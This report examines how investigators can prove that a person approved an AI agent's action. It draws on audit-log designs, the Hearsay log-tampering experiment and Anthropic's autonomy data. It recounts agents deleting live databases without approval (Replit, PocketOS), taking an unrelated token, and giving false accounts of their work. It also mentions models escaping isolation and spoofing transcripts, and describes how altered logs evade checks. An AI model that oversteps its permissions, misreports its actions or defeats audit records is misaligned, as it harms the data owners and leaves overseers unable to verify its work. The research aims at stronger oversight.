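| Trusted timestamp | An outside authority signs a hash together with the time | The authority |
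| Transparency log | An operator adds hashes to an append-only Merkle tree that others can inspect | The log's operator, less so if others monitor it |
| Public blockchain | Many computers store the published root | Nobody in particular, but the blockchain must stay available and its history must be final |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A timestamp or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. They reserve the blockchain for parties that have not agreed on whom to trust. They based this comparison on argument and did not test the alternatives.

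The timestamping authority signs whatever hash it receives, so a shop could obtain timestamps for two conflicting versions of its log. A transparency log is designed to reveal this, because anyone who looked would see both hashes. Web browsers already rely on this design to expose improperly issued website certificates.

A blockchain is probably unnecessary for most disputes over sign-off. A regulator could name an approved timestamping authority or log operator, so the shop and its customers would have a neutral party without having to negotiate over one. A blockchain is easier to justify when two companies' agents deal with each other across borders and no regulator covers both companies.

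Whatever the method, the checkpoint should be out of the agent's reach. Brömme cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped isolation during security tests and accessed other companies' systems. Outside investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts.

### Two draft formats for agent records

Two drafts submitted to the IETF would give agent logs a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies what a log contains and links its entries in a hash chain. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) focuses on who holds the records. SCITT is an IETF design for registering signed statements with an outside service.

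Sharif's first version, from March 2026, let an agent write every record after the action. Sharif concedes in the August revision that such a log could comply with the format without showing that any check had prevented an action. The revision therefore requires each entry to state whether the logger wrote it before, during or after the action. In systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, a record of the authorisation decision must precede any payment or other change to an outside system.

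A harness could still write an entry after the action and falsely label it "before". The draft forbids this, but only an independent recorder or an outside timestamp would expose it, and the draft recommends these for some agents without requiring them. A separate recorder also helps less than Sharif suggests. The draft assumes that the recorder has no incentive to leave anything out, but if the shop runs it, the shop's incentives still apply.

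Emirdag's draft requires an independent custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. The operator signs and numbers each record. The custodian checks that the number follows the previous one, saves the record in write-once storage and returns a signed receipt. If the shop later altered the refund entry, the entry would no longer match the custodian's copy. Emirdag acknowledges that the shop and the custodian could change the evidence if they colluded.

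The draft treats a gap in the numbers as evidence of suppression, even if an attacker controls the logging software. But a missing record leaves a gap only if it received a number before it disappeared. If the software never numbers the refund, the next action gets the number the refund would have had, and the custodian sees no gap.

Neither draft requires a record of the supervisor's approval. Sharif's draft has an optional field for a person who intervenes in or overrides an action, but it is unclear whether an ordinary click on "approve" should be recorded there. In Emirdag's draft, every authorisation field is optional at the minimum level, and one of those fields lists the agent's general permissions rather than anyone's approval of a particular refund.

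Both drafts also store a tool's arguments as hashes, so an investigator would need the original request from another source to confirm that an entry was for $1,200 on order 8841.

The prospects for a common standard are uncertain. Emirdag's draft expired on 15 October 2026, and Sharif's is an individual proposal. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group to define a shared model for agents' audit records. The IETF declined on 6 July. For now, an organization that adopts Emirdag's or Sharif's format has to design its own approval entry, and an outside auditor will need the organization's explanation to read it.

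## False and missing entries in agent records: the Hearsay experiment

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the harness wrote, including anything false. How much this matters depends on how often harnesses write false or incomplete logs and whether a later reader would notice. Dai and colleagues tested both with coding agents in *Hearsay*, which they posted in September 2026 and extended with more runs in November. The most reliable language model they tested detected about half of the changes they had made to the logs, a panel of people detected just over a third, and a mechanical comparison with an independent record detected nearly all. None of the changes involved a person's approval, so the results are only indirect evidence about sign-off.

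### An audit of sixteen frameworks

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found that none keeps a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness itself writes it. One of these adds a checksum, which the harness also computes. They left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

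Many of these frameworks also save a session file so that an agent can resume its work. Fourteen of the sixteen either keep no durable session file, or rewrite or delete it in normal operation. A deployer that used such a file as its log to meet the EU's six-month rule would have to copy it elsewhere before the framework overwrote or deleted it.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another company reached the same verdict on fifteen frameworks. It gave partial credit to the sixteenth, Aider, but human annotators sided with the first model. The other fifteen verdicts were not rechecked by humans. On other properties of the frameworks, two annotators agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 verdicts, just under the 80% minimum that Dai and colleagues had set, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. The main finding is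 more secure, because it would be wrong only if both models had overlooked the same feature.

### The runs and the altered logs

The experiment used five of the sixteen frameworks as harnesses. Aider, Cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Each harness attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt. Eight tasks used small artificial projects that reproduced faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data when it should change nothing. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of bugs from open-source projects.

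With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, this gave 5 × 14 × 2 = 140 runs. Dai and colleagues repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, which added another 84.

To test readers, the Hearsay experiment used copies of 115 logs from the Claude runs, each with a single change. Of these copies, 46 had an entry removed, 28 had an entry rewritten (for example, a failed test changed to a passed one), and 41 had an added entry for something that never happened.

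Clumsy changes would have made the test too easy, so Dai and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 5 both versions of each log side by side and asked it to pick the altered one. At first it was right 84% of the time, partly because added entries had the same identifiers and timestamps as the entries they imitated. After five rounds of repairs, it was right 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 61% of the time on the final versions, so the changes were still somewhat detectable.

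### What readers noticed

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the logs one at a time, without seeing the other version. Each model also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code. Twenty volunteers judged the same logs. Three people read each version, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
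|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most changes, but it also flagged two unaltered logs in five. Claude was the most reliable, but even its warnings would be weak evidence of tampering. If someone had altered one log in ten, Claude would flag about ten logs in every hundred, and about half of those would have been altered.

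Fabrications were easier to notice than omissions. Claude noticed 66% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions, while the human panel noticed 46% and 35%. Larger changes were no easier for Claude to notice, and its detection rate stayed between 44% and 53% across all four size quartiles.

The logs were much more useful for diagnosing bugs. Claude identified the fault behind the task in 91% of runs when it had the log, compared with 17% when it had only the final code. This could give an investigator too much confidence in the log, because a reader can diagnose a bug correctly from a log that is false elsewhere.

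The models' assessments of their own evidence were also inaccurate. Dai and colleagues required a quotation for each answer and used a mechanical rule to trace who or what had written it. The models labelled 87% to 96% of their quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words. Under the rule, the share was 41% to 69%, even counting tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written. A company that uses a language model to review its agents' logs should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

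### A valid hash chain over a false log

The altered copies simulate editing a log after the run, which a hash chain with an outside checkpoint would reveal. Dai and colleagues also tested a harness that wrote a false log from the start. They gave Aider a hash chain over its own log and modified Aider for 28 runs. In 14 runs, Aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a statement the model had never produced, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed.

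The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because Aider had computed the hashes from the false log. Zhao and colleagues cite the result alongside their proof that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete.

When asked simply whether a log was a faithful account of the run, Claude rejected all 14 logs with the invented statement, probably because they contained no output from the supposed tests. It was less reliable with missing replies, rejecting 7 of the 14 logs that lacked one but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected honest logs more often than incomplete ones. When asked only to describe what had happened, Claude repeated the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

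An invented approval might be harder to notice than an invented test run. Tests normally produce a lot of output, so missing output is easy to notice. An approval may be a single line, and a reader would not expect anything else with it.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

SWE-agent's logs had gaps even though Dai and colleagues had not tampered with it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent three calls together, and SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and asked for a single call. The model received this rejection and sent one call. SWE-agent saved that call but not the earlier reply or the rejection, so the log looked complete.

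In the 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the logs, affecting 19 runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of the missing calls because they arrived several at a time, and 14 because they included a setting that it did not accept. The other two are unexplained.

Nearly all the missing entries therefore concern actions the agent tried and the harness blocked. Such attempts can matter in a dispute over sign-off. A harness with this fault would hide that the shop agent switched from one refused refund to several smaller ones.

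The SWE-agent harness left more gaps in its logs with some models than with others. An automatic check found misleading logs in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, 19 runs were actually affected, and the check missed four of them. A company that tests its logging and later switches models should therefore test it again, even if the harness is unchanged. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33 misleading logs that the check found among all 365 unaltered logs.

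### Comparing the log with an independent ledger

Dai and colleagues discovered these gaps because their test environment kept its own account of every run, which they call a ledger. A harness must contact the language model to get replies, and it must start programs or change files to get anything done. The ledger covers both activities:

- **Model traffic.** A proxy, which is a relay between the harness and the model, stores every request and every reply.
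- **Activity on the computer.** A separate monitor records each program that starts and each file that changes. For some tests it also recorded each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.

The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness had no permission to write the ledger's independent entries and could reach the network only through the proxy. No outside connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

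Software then compares the log with the ledger. The harness omitted any reply or tool call that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or rewrote any passage in the log that has no match in the ledger. In the Aider runs with the invented test statement, for example, the ledger contained the model's real final reply and nothing after it, so the statement had no match.

Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the log into entries, and may also need a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it sends to the model.

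The ledger was much less useful without this software. When Dai and colleagues gave the model readers both the ledger and the log, the readers identified the fault no more often than before.

### How many changes the comparison found

| Test | False or altered logs detected | Unaltered logs flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
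| Claude runs, with the original log available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 84 GPT-5.5 runs are the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before any of the logs existed. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It also reported omissions in 15 unaltered logs, but SWE-agent had really left calls out of those logs, so these were not false alarms. To check that the rules weren't avoiding false alarms by never flagging anything, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs from this test and the DeepSeek test with the ledger of a different run,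 and the software flagged all 199.

The false-alarm rate for the DeepSeek runs is much less certain. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After reading the logs, Dai and colleagues added more exemptions, and the number fell to one. Most of the 37 alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. Even so, researchers can make almost any rule look accurate if they write exemptions after seeing the alarms.

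The 52 detections for Cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 include five omissions that the original scoring script missed because it could not properly read opencode's exported database. The software also reported omissions in six of Cline's unaltered logs, because Cline had shortened some long files when it logged them. Those reports were accurate, but an investigator would have had to work out that the gaps were harmless.

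Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would escape detection. The original rules caught 65 of 100 fabrications over two rounds of 50. The researchers repaired the rules after the first round, and the repaired version caught all 50 fabrications in the second. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline logs, while the original rules flagged none.

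The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checks, because SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent rewrite their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The minimum is about 1.08 times, enough for one copy of each log plus about 8% for the independent entries. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, which is negligible next to the model's reply time.

### When the ledger contains the same falsehood

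The comparison can fail if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its log, because the proxy then stores it too. Dai and colleagues tested this with 14 runs of mini-swe-agent. They added software that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log. Eleven of the runs had a failed result to change. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 and produced no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

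The agent fixed the bug in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the log alone that the bug remained, but when Claude also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent had fixed it. An independent copy of a false message can make it more convincing, so an investigator needs to know where in the process each part of a ledger was recorded.

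The software can also miss false entries at the end of a run. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, it missed one rewrite, which changed "failed" to "passed" in a log's last tool output. The proxy never received that output. An exit code can show that the program failed, but not what it printed. If an agent's last action is a refund, the investigator would need the payment system's own log to confirm the result.

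### The model provider's copies

The experiment assumes that a company running both the harness and the ledger doesn't rewrite them to match, although it could. The model provider's stored copies provide a check on this because the company cannot change them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs within 24 hours of each call. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and using the provider's copies for the comparison gave the same findings for all 84 runs.

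Such copies are not always available. In the later runs with Cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all 426 matched too.

They also may not last long. OpenAI, which provides GPT-5.5, stores responses from its Responses API, one of its main developer interfaces, for at least 30 days by default. It generally keeps its separate abuse-monitoring logs for no more than 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible customers can have the company keep neither their prompts nor the model's replies after it processes a request.

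The rejected job applicant who complained after five months could therefore easily be too late for this check. To keep the check possible, a company would have to retrieve the copies every few weeks and give them to an outside custodian. Even then, the copies would not show what a program did on the company's computers.

### Why the results do not cover approvals

Aider, Cline and opencode normally ask the user to confirm certain actions. Dai and colleagues answered all of these prompts in advance, so nobody approved or refused anything while the agents worked. Aider's logs nevertheless contain prompts asking whether to run a shell command, each followed by the answer "no". Someone who had only the log could easily think that a cautious user had refused each command.

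The researchers did not test false approval entries, and the ledger they built would probably not expose them. A click on "approve" goes from the user to the harness and need not pass through the model, start a program or change a file. A real approval and an invented one could therefore both appear as an entry in the log with nothing in the ledger. To distinguish them, the comparison would also need a record of approvals granted. The software also skips the prompts that a harness writes, because no independent component records where they came from.

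The experiment also used only short programming tasks, so it is uncertain how well the method would work elsewhere. Many agents now run for hours, and harnesses often summarise a long conversation so that the model can continue. Two of the 33 misleading logs were Aider's, and both omitted a summary that the model had written. Longer runs need more summaries, so their logs may have more gaps of this kind. One research team also ran the harness, the ledger and the model account in the experiment, whereas in a real dispute these might belong to companies with conflicting interests.

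### Identifying the author when no log survives

The comparison needs a log and a ledger, but sometimes an investigator has neither. Agents' text often ends up in emails and reports, far from any record of who or what wrote it. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to identify which of several agents wrote each part of a text. They call it implicit execution tracing, and it works like a watermark:

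1. Each agent has its own secret key. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software slightly biases these choices in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text.
2. An auditor who holds all the keys gives each token a score, x<sub>j</sub>(a), for how well token *j* fits agent *a*'s pattern.
3. One token reveals very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens, usually 64. In symbols, f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ x<sub>j</sub>(a), where the sum runs over the *w* tokens starting at position *t*.
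4. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that passage. A sustained shift in the scores suggests that another agent has taken over.

In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that inferred authorship from the text alone did little better than guessing. With four agents, for example, GPT-5 mini got about 31% right.

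Identifying the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. An evaluating model found the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases when transcripts included the agents' names, but in at most 4% without them. The watermark raised the rate without names to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

Editing weakens the signal. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unwatermarked text reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and translating the text into Chinese and back had a similar effect. These were ordinary changes, and Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the signal or forge another agent's.

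The method also cannot help with text that the agents wrote before anyone installed the watermark. It requires control over how the model chooses each token, so a company that uses a model over the internet would probably need the provider's cooperation.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that recovering authorship this way can neither repair a falsified log nor establish whether an agent followed a policy. If the shop's agent had emailed the customer to promise the $1,200 refund, the watermark might identify which agent wrote the email, but the text would contain no trace of the supervisor's decision.

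## Coding agents that ran without approval

Many developers answer a coding agent's permission prompts in advance, much as the Hearsay researchers did. Anthropic's usage data show how common this is, and two cases in which an agent deleted a company's live database show what people could establish afterwards. Nobody seriously disputes either deletion, but the evidence that no person approved them is thinner. It comes mostly from the customers who lost the data and from what the agents wrote when those customers questioned them.

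### How often Claude Code works without step-by-step approval

The figures on scale come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow its sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude models. They could examine these calls only individually, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's requests into sessions. The researchers used Claude for classification and, for privacy reasons, could check its work only against internal data.

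At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve, which removes all manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experience may not explain the whole rise. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

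Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic infers that these users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent. It argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right about safety, but monitoring is much harder than approval to prove from a log. An interruption can leave an entry, but if a user never interrupts, the log looks the same whether or not they were watching.

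The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls on the public API. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. But the researchers also could not observe reviews in customers' own systems, and counting those would raise the share. The API figures are therefore only a rough guide to how people use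 agents, and they cannot be used to determine whether a particular agent had an approval it needed.

### How often users accept a prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which repeated permission prompts can lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent sometimes presents for approval. Most permission prompts probably concern harmless commands, as the company acknowledges, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

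A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. All but 143 testers approved it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than developers at work, who may refuse more often. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

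Many approval prompts never appear. Users can write allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command, so the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which turns the prompts off.

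Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In auto mode, a classifier (software that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) decides whether to allow each tool call. If it blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier's decision is not a person's sign-off, although it may well be safer than a tired developer's, since the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the controlled test. A small firm that required a developer to approve every command, and relied on the old default to enforce this, could have begun running the agent unattended on 14 August without anyone there changing a setting.

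### What an auto-approve setting proves

A log entry showing that auto-approve was on when an agent acted is direct evidence that the software asked nobody about that action. Without such an entry, an investigator needs a complete log of granted approvals to prove that one is missing. If a policy required a person to approve each deletion, an entry for the setting and an entry for a deletion would together be strong evidence that the agent ran unattended.

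The harness writes the log entry for the approval setting, as it does most other entries. But this entry counts against whoever was running the agent, so there is less reason to suspect that they forged it.

The company could reply that someone approved the deletion another way, such as by telephone. It could also argue that the user approved everything in advance by turning on auto-approve. The second argument is weak because approving whatever the agent does in an afternoon is not approval of a specific action or a defined batch.

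The log must also record when the mode changed, since a Claude Code user can switch modes with one keyboard shortcut. A log that records only the starting mode could misrepresent everything after the switch. The investigator also needs the allow-rules, because a session in manual mode might contain hundreds of commands that ran under a rule for Python and only two that a person approved.

Anthropic held the evidence for the usage figures because it makes both the model and the harness. A customer can also hold this evidence. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures supervision by combining exported Claude Code activity data with records from the code-hosting service GitHub. When the agent and the model come from different companies, the model provider may have copies of the requests and replies, which Dai and colleagues matched against their ledger, but no record of whether auto-approve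 was on.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent had been instructed not to proceed without human approval. On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database.

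If those instructions were in force, the agent was running unattended. The instructions were evidently only text that the model could read, since the agent was still able to delete the database during the freeze.

Most of the public evidence is screenshots of the chat that Lemkin posted on X. The agent wrote its side of the conversation, Replit's software stored and displayed it, and Lemkin chose which parts to publish. The deletion itself is better supported, because Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive apologised for it, and his company was in a position to check. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry, however, uses "reportedly" for both the deletion and the agent's fake data.

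The screenshots are much weaker evidence of why the deletion happened. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already mentioned the deletion, the freeze and the lack of permission, so a model could have produced a full admission by agreeing with it. The agent also attributed the deletion to panic, which no log could confirm.

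Other parts of the agent's account were wrong. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but Nolan reports that Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data. A day before he found the deletion, he had asked it to write an apology email about earlier problems, and he said the email contained lies or half-truths. An investigator who relied on the agent's admission would therefore be trusting a source that had repeatedly given false information in the same project.

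According to the same documentation, a rollback on Replit also reverted the "AI conversation context". A customer who used it to recover a database could erase part of the record of what the agent had been told and how it had replied. Lemkin had his screenshots, but someone who restored the data before investigating might have had nothing. Keeping a copy of the conversation outside the project would let customers recover their data without losing this evidence.

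The public evidence does not yet show what led the agent to issue the command, or whether its false statement about the rollback was anything more than a bad guess. Replit's server logs could establish the exact command and when it was issued. They would be less useful for explaining why the agent issued it, because command logs do not record the reasons for a command.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

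PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent working in its staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. The agent was Cursor, made by the company Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day, described what happened:

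1. The agent came across login details that did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service. It found one in an unrelated file, which Crane's company had created for adding and removing web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request in GraphQL, a language that programs use to read or change data on a server. The request called an operation named "volumeDelete" and gave the volume's identifier.
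4. Railway's server deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

It is less clear here than in the Replit case that a rule required approval. In its later explanation, which Crane published, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. A sensible developer would extend that rule to something as much worse as deleting a storage volume, but its wording did not cover the deletion, which is not a git command. Crane also cites Cursor's public advice that a person should approve privileged operations, but that advice, from the company's blog, does not establish what its software was set to do on one customer's computer.

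Crane does not say which of Cursor's approval settings was on. If Cursor was set to run commands automatically, its log could prove that nobody approved this command. If it was set to ask first, either someone clicked "approve" or the approval step failed. Crane insists that the agent acted entirely on its own, which makes a deliberate approval unlikely, but someone could have clicked "approve" out of habit, which would fit most of his account.

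Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deleted production database to illustrate what an investigation must determine: which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a person approved it. For PocketOS, the public evidence answers only the first. The answers to the other two would have to come from records that different companies wrote:

| Record | Writer | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
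| Explanation after the deletion | The model, in reply to Crane | That the model produced this text |
| Session log | Cursor | The command, the approval setting and any click |
| Stored requests and replies | Anthropic, if it kept them | The model's output requesting the command |
| API log | Railway | The time of the request and the token used |

Railway's account is the most useful evidence so far, because neither the agent nor Cursor controlled its servers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab confirmed that the API carried out a request made with a valid token. He added that it would have treated a command from a person or a script the same way. Railway's record can therefore confirm the deletion, but not who or what used the token. The evidence that an agent sent the request comes from Crane's account and whatever Cursor logged.

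### Two unreliable accounts of the PocketOS deletion

The agent's explanation attracted the most attention, and many headlines called it a confession. Parts of it fit the other evidence, since the agent did send a destructive request that Crane had not asked for. But the line "I violated every principle I was given" goes further than the git rule the explanation quotes. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. No log entry could confirm a guess, and the model may have just produced a plausible reason once Crane asked for one. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can produce what a user seems to want. Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's.

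Crane was also wrong when he wrote that the backups had gone with the volume and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. His mistake was understandable, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane confirmed the recovery on 26 April.

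Crane and Railway still disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower types that covered a single workspace or project, and says someone created this one with access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a customer who never noticed the narrower options would describe the system much as Crane did. Critics on social media also blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

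Neither a valid token nor a grant that an agent obtains with its own credentials counts as human sign-off. Railway could truthfully report that the request was authorised, but as far as the public evidence shows, nobody had agreed to this deletion beforehand.

Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. The delay gives customers time to undo a mistake but creates no record of approval. Crane proposed that destructive requests require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent could easily type the name, so a reply from a phone it cannot reach would be better. Railway could log that reply separately from Cursor, giving investigators the independent record of approval that this case lacks.

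### Unapproved actions that cause no damage

Both deletions became public because the damage was obvious. Lemkin's database was gone, and on the morning after the PocketOS deletion, rental staff had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Later reports also involve obvious damage. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, is about months of lost work.

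If the volume had contained only test data, as the PocketOS agent believed, the agent would still have taken a token from an unrelated file and deleted the volume without being asked. The staging environment might then have worked, and Crane would have had little reason to check how. Similarly, the online shop's customer would not complain about receiving $1,200 that no supervisor had approved.

Public collections of incidents have the same bias. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the case as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. Counting such entries gives a rough idea of how often unapproved actions lead to publicised harm, but not of how often agents take them. The gap between the two could be very large, since only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's API sample appeared irreversible.

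A provider's reviews can find some cases that never make the news. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. These percentages do not apply to ordinary sessions, because the sample contained only flagged ones. Still, serious unrequested actions seem to occur even where users approve commands by hand, and for some of them a log might show that the user accepted the prompt.

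Blocked actions are another source of evidence. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The attempt did no damage, and the company knows about it because the classifier blocked it. A harness that omits blocked calls from its log, as SWE-agent did in the Hearsay experiment, would not preserve this evidence.

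To estimate how often agents act without required approval, researchers would have to sample sessions at random, whether or not anything went wrong, and compare each agent's actions with the rules it was supposed to follow. Anthropic has the approval settings for Claude Code but generally not its customers' internal policies, and customers who never turned on log export may have no lasting record of the settings.

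## Electronic logs for truck drivers

US trucking has routine checks that AI agents lack. Inspectors stop millions of trucks a year, often when nothing has gone wrong, and compare drivers' logs with the legal limits on working hours. Since 18 December 2017, most of those logs have had to come from an electronic logging device connected to the truck's engine. Drivers at small companies broke the hours rules much less often once they had the devices, but their crashes did not fall. False logs are still among the violations inspectors cite most.

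The hours rules are meant to keep drivers alert. They don't require anyone to sign off on specific actions. But as with AI agents, the work happens out of sight, and the person who keeps the log may have a reason to falsify it.

### From paper logbooks to a device on the engine

A US truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, and weekly limits also apply. A driver with a paper logbook could drive for 13 hours and write down 11. Many had a reason to do this because their pay depended on the miles they drove.

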